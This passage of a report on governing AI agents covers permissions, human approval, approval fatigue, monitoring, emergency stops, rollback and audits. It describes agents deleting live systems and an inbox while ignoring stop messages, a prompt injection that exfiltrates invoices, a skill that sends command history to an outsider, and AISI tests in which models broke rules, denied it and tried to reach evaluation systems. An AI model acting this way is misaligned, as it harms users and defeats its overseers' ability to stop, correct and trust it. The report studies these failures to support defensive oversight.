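Cequence sells software that checks an agent's authority when the agent acts, and its co-founder promotes the product in the release. With 202 respondents, the 34% figure could be off by six or seven percentage points even if the sample were random. The contrast between 92% and 34% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that gives an agent very narrow permissions from the start could reasonably be confident without checking each action again. The release doesn't measure how many agents have too much access.

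In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured excess access directly rather than asking people to assess their own companies. They examined "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions and code for teaching an agent a task. One skill tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also has the agent collect network settings and the user's command history, and send the report to an outsider on Telegram.

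Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. They ran tasks with suspicious actions removed and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or just under 10%. Their tool also did well on 200 hand-labelled skills. Restricting excessive actions reduced them by 89%, and every legitimate task they tested still worked.

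This is better evidence than the survey, but it covers public skills, not the agents that large companies run internally. It also shows a limit of fixed permissions, since the same permission can be appropriate for one task and excessive for another. For example, sending a report to an outside address is legitimate only if the user asked for it.

### What the software supplies and what the deployer must add

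MCP software gives deployers useful parts of an access control system, but not a complete one. The specification does not cover how the authorization server works, and Tabata expects many companies to connect MCP to their existing identity systems.

| Step | What MCP software can supply | What the deployer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login process and tokens for clients | A separate account for each agent, with a responsible person |
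| Scope | A request for the permission a call needs | Narrow permissions and a list of approved servers |
| Check at each action | Rejection of expired tokens and tokens for other servers | Rules on whose records a call may open and how much it may spend |
| Sub-agents | A ban on servers forwarding tokens | A narrower credential for each sub-agent |
| Removal | Support for tokens that expire | A register of credentials and someone who revokes them |

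Servers on an employee's own computer need extra care. They normally take their credentials from the computer's settings, and they run with the same privileges as the client. A client that offers one-click installation must show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval. The guidance also recommends, but doesn't require, a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach. If the client doesn't provide one, the deployer has to.

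### Amazon's Kiro incident

Permissions were central to the 13-hour outage that Amazon's coding agent Kiro set off in December 2025. The fullest account, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro change a live system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

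Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers hadn't asked for approval.

Amazon disputed the story the next day. In its statement, the company described an "extremely limited event" that affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

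The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the main incident are mostly compatible. Kiro produced the plan to delete the environment, and the role allowed it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might have hesitated or asked a colleague first. Permissions that are safe enough for a person may depend on habits like these, which an agent doesn't acquire along with the permissions.

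If Amazon's explanation is correct, the failure was an effectiveness gap, because an access control existed but let through a deletion it should have stopped. Calling this "user error" blames the people who set up or used the role, but it also means that one wrong setting was enough to expose a live system. Kiro's default request for authorisation evidently didn't prevent the deletion either, and it is unclear from either account whether somebody approved the plan or had turned the request off.

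Someone could have found the wrong setting beforehand by using an account with the same role to try to delete a test copy of the environment. Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, but the only one it names in its statement is mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It doesn't mention giving Kiro its own identity or narrower permissions. Peer review can stop a bad plan even when a role is too broad, but only if the reviewer understands what the agent is about to do.

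## Human approval and its limits

After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second person to review changes to live systems. Most governance frameworks also rely on some form of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that these frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it.

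### Forms of oversight

The online shop could have an employee approve every action its refund agent proposes, including each search of the order database. Or it could require approval only for risky actions, such as refunds above €50. An employee could also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or read the records the next morning and correct any mistakes.

Each form of human oversight requires time, information, competence and the authority to refuse, but in different proportions. Approving every action takes by far the most time. Approving only risky actions takes less, but each request arrives without the steps that led to it, so the reviewer needs a good summary of them. A person who is meant to interrupt the agent has to keep up with its work as it happens. Someone who reads the records afterwards has as much time as necessary and may notice patterns across hundreds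 of actions, but can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

It is easy to overlook whether the person approving an agent's actions has the authority to refuse them. If a shop manager counts how many refunds an employee clears per hour, the employee can refuse a refund but has a good reason not to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of a real preference. A refusal may not stop the agent either, because agents look for another route after a denial. An employee who rejects a €90 refund may also have to check that the agent doesn't send a €90 voucher instead.

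In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Their remedies include rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and keeping them in practice at the underlying work. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older automation and chatbots, so it is still unclear how quickly people lose skills by supervising agents.

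### A day's review

Suppose a company has 40 agents that each take 150 actions a day, or 6,000 in total. At 30 seconds per action, approving every one would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. If the company requires approval for only 5% of actions, reviewers get 300 requests a day and need two and a half hours.

Now suppose that 6 of the day's actions are harmful, that the gate holds half of them for review, and that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they see. The reviewers stop about 2, and about 4 go through. Three of those 4 never reached a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers would have stopped only 3. A better gate would help more, because if it held 90% of the harmful actions, the same reviewers would stop nearly 4.

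Suppose a reviewer receives 300 requests, of which 297 are harmless. The reviewer approves 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, and the harmful request may look no different from the rest.

Sending more requests to people can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention declines with every request, and finds that safety peaks well before the gate holds every action for review. The model assumes fatigue, so it can't show that real reviewers tire in this way. The paper also reports that people who labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A company's own staff may therefore disagree about what the gate should hold.

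### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic, which can follow whole Claude Code sessions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users.

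Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users mostly interrupt for practical reasons. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how much harm people prevent.

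The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Asking helps when a request is vague, but only 11% of these stops were to get approval before an action, and an agent that misjudges a risk won't ask about it.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. On Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

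Anthropic concludes that a law requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits when they run without interruption, but the 50 hours of review in the example also support its conclusion.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always grant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93% in March 2026, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

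*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, with some overlap, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports show that many users had waived approval or lacked the information to use it well, but not how often approval prompts prevented damage.

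### Telling careful review from careless review

A 97% acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless. In the example with 40 agents, a perfect reviewer would reject the 3 harmful requests out of 300 and approve the rest, for an acceptance rate of 99%. Someone who approved everything without reading would let all 3 through, but their acceptance rate would be only one percentage point higher.

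A company can test whether its reviewers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by planting dangerous requests that the system will never carry out and counting how many the reviewers refuse. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones. Approving requests faster than anyone could read them, or never opening the supporting records, is a weaker sign of carelessness.

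Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 13.6% refusal rate, the reviewers in the example would stop one harmful action every two or three days, while about 6 occurred each day.

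The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because most testers missed the command even early in a session. One reason may be that they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose. Developers protecting their own company's database might do better.

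Anthropic used the study to justify making an automated check the default, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. It has done less well on real cases. In March it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped a user's request, while blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions. It often identified the missed actions as dangerous but wrongly classified them as approved by the user. The sample is small and the check has changed since, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

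The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection. He would rather follow the principle of least privilege and run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

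In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate for this code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

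Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to comment less. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not measure the code's quality. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it did not find the decline in the language of their reviews that earlier research on habituation might predict. Even at the end of the first study, reviewers withheld approval more than half the time, which is very different from clicking through permission prompts.

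### Giving the reviewer better information

An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval request omits the information that would show the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then requests permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

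Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four versions of an approval screen. Volunteers shown a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those shown the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The best version gave the same facts and explained how they connected, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoices, and volunteers who used it approved 24.2%.

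Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers the facts. Connecting those facts brought a further gain, but it could be chance, since only 20 people used each version. Better information also slowed decisions, with a median of 33 seconds on the best screen and 16 on the simplest. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful request in a hundred.

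In simulated tasks with an attack, one agent did something forbidden in 52 of 120 runs. Software that tracked where each file's contents came from cut that to 6 without any reviewer, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting such software handle clear cases and sending people the ones where it lacks evidence. That would make each request more worth reading, but this approach depends on the software having a complete record of what the agent did.

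### Moving judgement earlier

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should exercise more of their judgement before the agent starts. If a person has to approve each action, there is little point in delegating to an agent, but a review of overall patterns may come too late to prevent harm.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary. But over a week, it turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader cares about supervising them. Someone who approved each refusal separately would probably never notice the pattern.

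Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" for the agent. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values that apply when the rules don't settle a case, and when to hand a decision back to a person. The person in charge later checks the records against the agenda and revises it. The shop's agenda might cap total refunds per buyer, require fair treatment of customers who can't send a photograph, and hand over any case where the photograph doesn't match the order. If a weekly review showed that the agent was refusing nearly everyone without a photograph, the shop would rewrite the part about those customers.

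The person who sets the agenda would also have to answer for harm within their role, even if they had done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues use "answer for" to mean giving reasons to those affected, which may or may not lead to blame.

Some of Anthropic's usage data supports having people review an agent's plan before it starts work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with a plan, perhaps because it describes what they will end up with. But many rejections may be about taste or technique, so the figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions more often by reviewing plans.

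*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simpler form of advance judgement, with discouraging results. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

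The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who were asked to approve each action blocked 60%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the simulated day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

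Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a person who agrees to $12 travel insurance may want it. The rules were also very broad, and nobody could inspect the results and revise the rules, which is central to Baum and colleagues' proposal. Yan's experiment therefore doesn't refute their approach, but it shows that people who can decide in advance often put the decision off. It also supports their own worry that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control.

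### Whether earlier judgement satisfies the law

From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with this requirement. Records that a person can compare with the agenda would help overseers understand and monitor the agent, while hand-over conditions and limits built into the software would help them override or stop it. The deployer, which must assign competent people to oversight, could be responsible for writing the agenda. The provider would have to supply an agent that can follow the agenda and keep usable records.

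This argument omits one item on the article's list, that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. This matters because a person who reads weekly records can become as careless as one who clicks through prompts. A written agenda also would not satisfy the article on its own. If an employer wrote excellent criteria for a hiring agent but read the results only once a month, nobody could override a wrongful rejection before the applicant received it.

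Baum and colleagues propose combining the agenda with human intervention during the work, using the agenda to determine when a person steps in. With those hand-overs and a way to stop the agent, their approach could plausibly count as proportionate oversight under Article 14. But the oversight must also be effective, and so far there is little evidence that this kind is. Baum and colleagues think that today's agents don't meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until they can provide it. They leave open whether going ahead anyway would break the law, because that depends on the case.

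An employer could gather some of the missing evidence before then by planting applications that its agenda requires the agent to hand over, such as one from a qualified candidate with an unusual career. It could then count how many reach a recruiter, and how many the recruiter decides correctly on an ordinary working day.

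## Monitoring, stopping and undoing what an agent does

Some unwanted actions will get past an agent's permissions, its runtime checks and its human reviewers. Long tasks make this more likely because errors add up. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a former OpenAI engineer's warning that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a system gets all 20 steps right only about 36% of the time. When an agent makes a serious mistake, someone has to notice, stop it, contain the damage and repair what they can.

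Suppose the courier's system develops a fault at three in the morning and starts reporting delivered parcels as lost. For each one, the online shop's agent orders a replacement and emails the customer. The shop requires approval for refunds but not for replacements, so these actions go through immediately. The agent takes 20 actions a minute, enough to deal with ten parcels.

If an automatic stop takes effect after two minutes, the agent takes 40 further actions and orders 20 replacements. If an employee discovers the problem after three hours, on arriving at six, the agent has taken 3,600 further actions and ordered 1,800 replacements. At €40 each, the unwanted orders from the same mistake cost €800 after two minutes and €72,000 after three hours.

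That delay includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. Noticing the problem takes nearly all of the three hours, so a better stop button would hardly help.

Stopping an agent within two minutes can still be too late. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. One command can delete a whole folder, so the number of tool calls may be a poor measure of the damage. When deletions are this fast, an organisation has to rely on narrow permissions beforehand and good backups afterwards.

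### What a useful log contains

The employee who arrives at six needs to know what the agent did, which customers it affected, and why it acted. A log of 1,800 entries reading only "replacement ordered, successful" would not help much.

For each action, the log should record the time, the agent's own identity, the person or event that started the task, the full contents of the tool call and the response from the outside service. The employee could then trace every replacement to a report from the courier. The log should also record the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use, and the decision of any runtime check, including refusals. When the agent changes a record, the log should keep the earlier value so that someone can reverse that one change without restoring a whole backup.

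In its catalogue of controls, the AI assurance firm LatticeFlow recommends logging exchanges between user and agent, exchanges between agent and tools, and the model's reasoning. An investigator can trust a record of tool calls more than the reasoning, because the orchestrator or the outside service can record those calls independently of the model, whereas the model generates the reasoning itself.

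Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 runs each and caught all five breaking the rules of a task. When the testers asked about it, the models identified their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. Some had also generated hardly any reasoning for the step where they broke the rules. Customer-service agents may break rules less often than models in hacking tests, but a company still shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of an incident.

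Detailed logs create another copy of customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. An investigator may later want a record the shop has already deleted.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Even a complete log won't stop a faulty agent overnight if nobody is reading it. The simplest remedy is a program that raises an alert when activity passes a threshold. If the shop normally sends four replacements a night, the threshold could be ten in an hour, which the faulty agent would reach in its first minute. The alert then has to reach someone who is awake, or the program has to stop the agent automatically.

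Thresholds work badly for slow problems. An agent that sends one needless replacement a night will never set off this alert, and the shop would find the problem only by checking a sample of cases or comparing its replacements with the courier's later records. The threshold will also produce false alarms, for instance when a van carrying 200 parcels catches fire. If staff get too many false alarms, they may raise the threshold until it no longer catches much.

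Some problems don't show up in any single system. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* describes a company whose agents closed sales, booked revenue, ordered services from suppliers and adjusted commissions in four programs. Every action was within the rules, and no alert fired. But in 87 cases the commission exceeded the profit left on the deal after outside costs, and someone found this only by comparing margins across the systems by hand. PwC sells advice on such controls, so the case is best read as an illustration. It still shows the value of giving each task one reference number that every system records, so that software can add up the effects of the whole chain of actions.

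A second language model can look for problems that no threshold describes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable (frontier) models are becoming harder to monitor in AISI's pre-release tests.

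Ordinary security tools still help. In one of AISI's cheating tests, a setup error had made the test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and a security alert caught the attempt.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Noticing a problem immediately doesn't help if the stop command doesn't work. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, even though she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to.

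Willison reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She shut down the processes there by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

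Krebs on Security (2026) and several other outlets covered the incident, but they all relied on Yue's own posts, so their agreement adds little evidence. Her account is still credible because she included screenshots and called the episode a "rookie mistake". The extent of the damage is less certain. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. One command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep. It also moved messages to the trash, so she could probably have restored many of them.

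According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably held much less text. As with Replit's code freeze, no control enforced the instruction. If the agent's access to the mailbox had been read-only, it could have suggested deletions but not carried them out.

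The stop commands failed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware notes that readers told Yue OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 adds "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases clearly resemble her messages.

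The new version still requires the whole message to match a stop phrase, and "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the notes. Strict matching prevents the agent from halting at messages like "remind me to stop at the chemist", but somebody watching their email disappear shouldn't have to remember the right wording. A stop button that works from a phone and acts directly on the orchestrator would avoid the problem.

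### Halting an agent and revoking its access

Halting an agent means the orchestrator no longer prompts the model for actions or carries them out. Revoking the agent's access makes outside services reject its credentials. In an emergency, an organisation usually needs to do both.

A halted agent's credentials still work. A sub-agent that holds a copy of them can carry on, and so can the agent itself if something restarts it. In OpenClaw 2026.9.2, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, which the *Release notes* (2026) list as an improvement. This is convenient after a power cut but could be dangerous after an emergency stop. Before resetting a session, an earlier version, 2026.2.14 (OpenClaw, 2026), aborts the active work and clears the queue, and it reports a failure if the agent doesn't stop in time. Without that report, an operator might wrongly assume the agent had stopped.

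Revoking an agent's access without halting the agent leaves its loop running. The model receives error messages and may generate calls that attempt the same action another way. Some services also accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so the agent may keep its access for several minutes after someone revokes it.

Halting an agent and revoking its credentials does not cancel requests that other systems have already accepted. When the shop's employee does both at six, the warehouse still has up to 1,800 orders to pack, so the employee has to call the warehouse too. The employee should also save the agent's logs and working memory before anyone deletes them, as the federal incident practices advise.

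Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. If the agent is stopped after ordering a replacement but before noting it in the customer's file, the next agent or employee may order another. A well-designed stop either finishes the action in progress or reverses it, and records which it did.

### Keeping the damage small

The shop can limit how much damage a fault does before anyone notices it. If the ordering system accepts at most 30 replacements an hour from all agents together, three hours of errors produce 90 unwanted orders instead of 1,800. But when a van full of parcels really is lost, the cap makes most of those customers wait until morning.

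Delaying an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it. Suppose the shop holds each of the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending it. An automatic stop after two minutes would block all 20 emails. A manual stop after three hours would block only those from the last ten minutes, about 100 of 1,800, so the delay helps mainly when detection is fast.

The consultancy Bain recommends circuit breakers, which cut an agent off automatically when something crosses a limit, and a fallback to simpler rules or to a person. For example, after ten replacements in an hour, the shop's agent could lose the ability to place orders but still answer customers' questions. A false alarm would then disrupt the business much less than if it shut the agent down completely, so the shop can set a lower threshold.

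### What can and cannot be undone

Repairing a mistake can mean restoring the earlier state or taking a new action that makes up for the old one. Which is possible depends on the action and often on how much time has passed.

| Action | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a record | Restore the earlier value from the log | Decisions that people based on the wrong value |
| Deleting files | Restore a backup | Loss of work done since the backup |
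| Ordering a replacement | Cancel it before dispatch, or ask for it back | Postage, and goods that customers keep |
| Paying money | Ask the recipient or the bank to return it | Money the recipient has already spent |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in the meantime |
| Revealing personal data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies, and the recipient's knowledge |

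Nobody can truly undo sending a message or disclosing data once someone has read it. So when deciding whether to require approval, whether an agent can take such actions matters more than how often it gets them wrong.

Even a reversible action can be awkward to reverse. If the shop restores its whole database to three o'clock, it also erases the genuine orders customers placed between three and six. It's better to reverse the agent's changes one by one, but the shop then needs a log of the earlier values and a check that nobody has changed the same records since.

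Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, and PocketOS's weren't. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show can't air. An agent may also misjudge what people can recover, as Replit's agent did.

Bain argues that an untested stop-and-rollback procedure isn't a control. By that standard, most large companies lack one. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed 804 senior decision-makers at companies that use agents and found that 30% had robust, fully tested rollback. On a question about coverage, 43% of answers indicated that recovery processes didn't extend to all agents or types of incident, though this group may overlap with the 30%.

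The study's sponsor, Rubrik, sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, so it benefits from a low figure. But respondents have reason to overstate how well prepared they are, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. The survey also ended in January 2026. IT Brief UK reports that in a separate survey by Rubrik's research unit, 88% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders couldn't roll back agents' actions without disruption. That leaves 12% who could, well below 30%, but a tested rollback may still cause disruption, such as taking a company's website offline for an hour.

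### Whether monitoring and recovery reduce harm

The largest recent survey on these controls is by the professional services firm EY (2026). In July and August, EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior business and government leaders whose organisations all use agents. EY found that 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and that 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. Only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

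The 65% is less reassuring than it looks, because the question combines halting an agent with revoking its access. An organisation that can cancel an agent's credentials but can't end its loop still counts towards the 65%. The figure also doesn't measure how long it takes to notice a problem. The shop could truthfully answer yes and still fail to stop its agent before it ordered 1,800 replacements.

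EY also asked what happened when agents went wrong. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action, 77% of the 6% group had stopped every such action before it took effect, against 62% of the rest. The combined controls may well prevent harm, but EY acknowledges that the comparison shows only a correlation.

Organisations in the 6% group probably differ from the others in many ways. They may have more money, better engineers or narrower permissions, any of which could prevent incorrect actions regardless of the monitoring. The same leaders also assessed both the monitoring and the record of incorrect actions, and someone who rates their organisation's monitoring highly may be inclined to rate its record highly too.

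The number of errors also affects whether a company stops "every one". Suppose two companies each stop 90% of incorrect actions. A company whose agents make one error in a year has a 90% chance of stopping it, while a company whose agents make five has about a 59% chance of stopping them all, assuming each error is independent. A gap as large as EY's could therefore appear between companies with equally good controls.

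Poor monitoring could distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because an organisation that never notices some harmful actions may sincerely report that it stopped them all. In that case the 62% is too high, and the real difference is larger than 15 percentage points. The survey didn't measure severity either, so a badly worded internal note and a misdirected payment could count the same.

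The 6% group is also small, at about 105 organisations, and the comparison includes only those that reported an incorrect action. Even with a random sample, the 77% could be off by eight percentage points or more. EY sells advice on AI governance, but it says clearly that its survey doesn't assess whether controls are effective.

A company with 200 similar agents could test how well automatic detection and stopping works by adding it to a random half. It could plant the same harmless faults in all 200 and count the unwanted actions that agents in each half complete before they stop. It could then ask staff to reverse those actions, and record how many they reverse and how long it takes.

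## What audits, certificates and public records show

Customers and regulators usually can't plant faults in a company's agents and measure the damage, as the company itself can, so they rely on audits, certificates and whatever the company publishes. These sources establish very different things, and readers can't tell from the word "audited" on a company's website what has been established.

### What an auditor can establish

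Under the online shop's rule, its agent may prepare a refund, but only a listed employee may release it. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading the handbook. To confirm that somebody designed a control for it, the auditor has to inspect the payment system on a particular day and check that the agent's account can't release money and that the program in front of the payment service requires an approval.

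To show that the control ran, an auditor needs records from a longer period. The auditor might pick 25 refunds from the past six months and look for the approval behind each one. Such a sample can easily miss a short failure. If the check was off for three days out of 180 and refunds were spread evenly, 25 random refunds have only about a one-in-three chance of including any from those days. Because the shop's records are already digital, it is better to have a program compare every refund with its approval.

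A shop could have all this evidence in perfect order while an employee approves 300 refunds a day without reading them. To establish that the control works, the auditor has to try to get money out without approval and test the employees with planted requests. Even these tests cover only the tricks the auditor thought of.

### Where the certificates fit

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is mainly evidence about policies and procedures. The auditor will want to see completed impact assessments and evidence that managers reviewed them. But the certificate doesn't establish that an AI agent that issues refunds has a spending limit, or that the limit works. It also covers only the activities named in its scope, which the company proposes.

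In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls operated over a period, often six months or a year.

Type 2 reports can be useful evidence about agents. For example, if the accountants tested how quickly the company removes old credentials, the results may also apply to agents' credentials. But the company writes the system description that the accountants examine, and may leave its agents out. The criteria also predate agents and focus on security and data handling, so a company can get a clean report even if its agent refunds the wrong customers.

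AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for agents. BSI, which sells audits for the standard, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that certification combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with an audit of the company's policies, processes and operational controls. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards, with outside testing every quarter and certification every year.

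Because of the testing, AIUC-1 comes closer than the other two to showing that controls work. Its weakness is that the vendor chooses what is tested and who audits it. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools and data. AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, also accredits the auditors itself. If the shop later connects a certified agent to its payment service, the certificate is still genuine, but nobody has tested the agent with that access.

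| What the evidence establishes | How an auditor checks it at the shop | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Reads the refund rule | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for policies on managing AI |
| Somebody designed a control | Inspects the agent's account and the approval check on one day | SOC 2 Type 1 report |
| The control ran over a period | Compares months of refunds with their approvals | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
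| The control worked | Tries to get refunds without approval and plants bad requests | AIUC-1's technical tests, for the attacks tried |

Test results also depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose firm sells audits, illustrate this with published results from tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address in its input. The model never did when given a plain request. It did 51% of the time when the input also contained one example of a model giving away an address, and 84% of the time with three examples.

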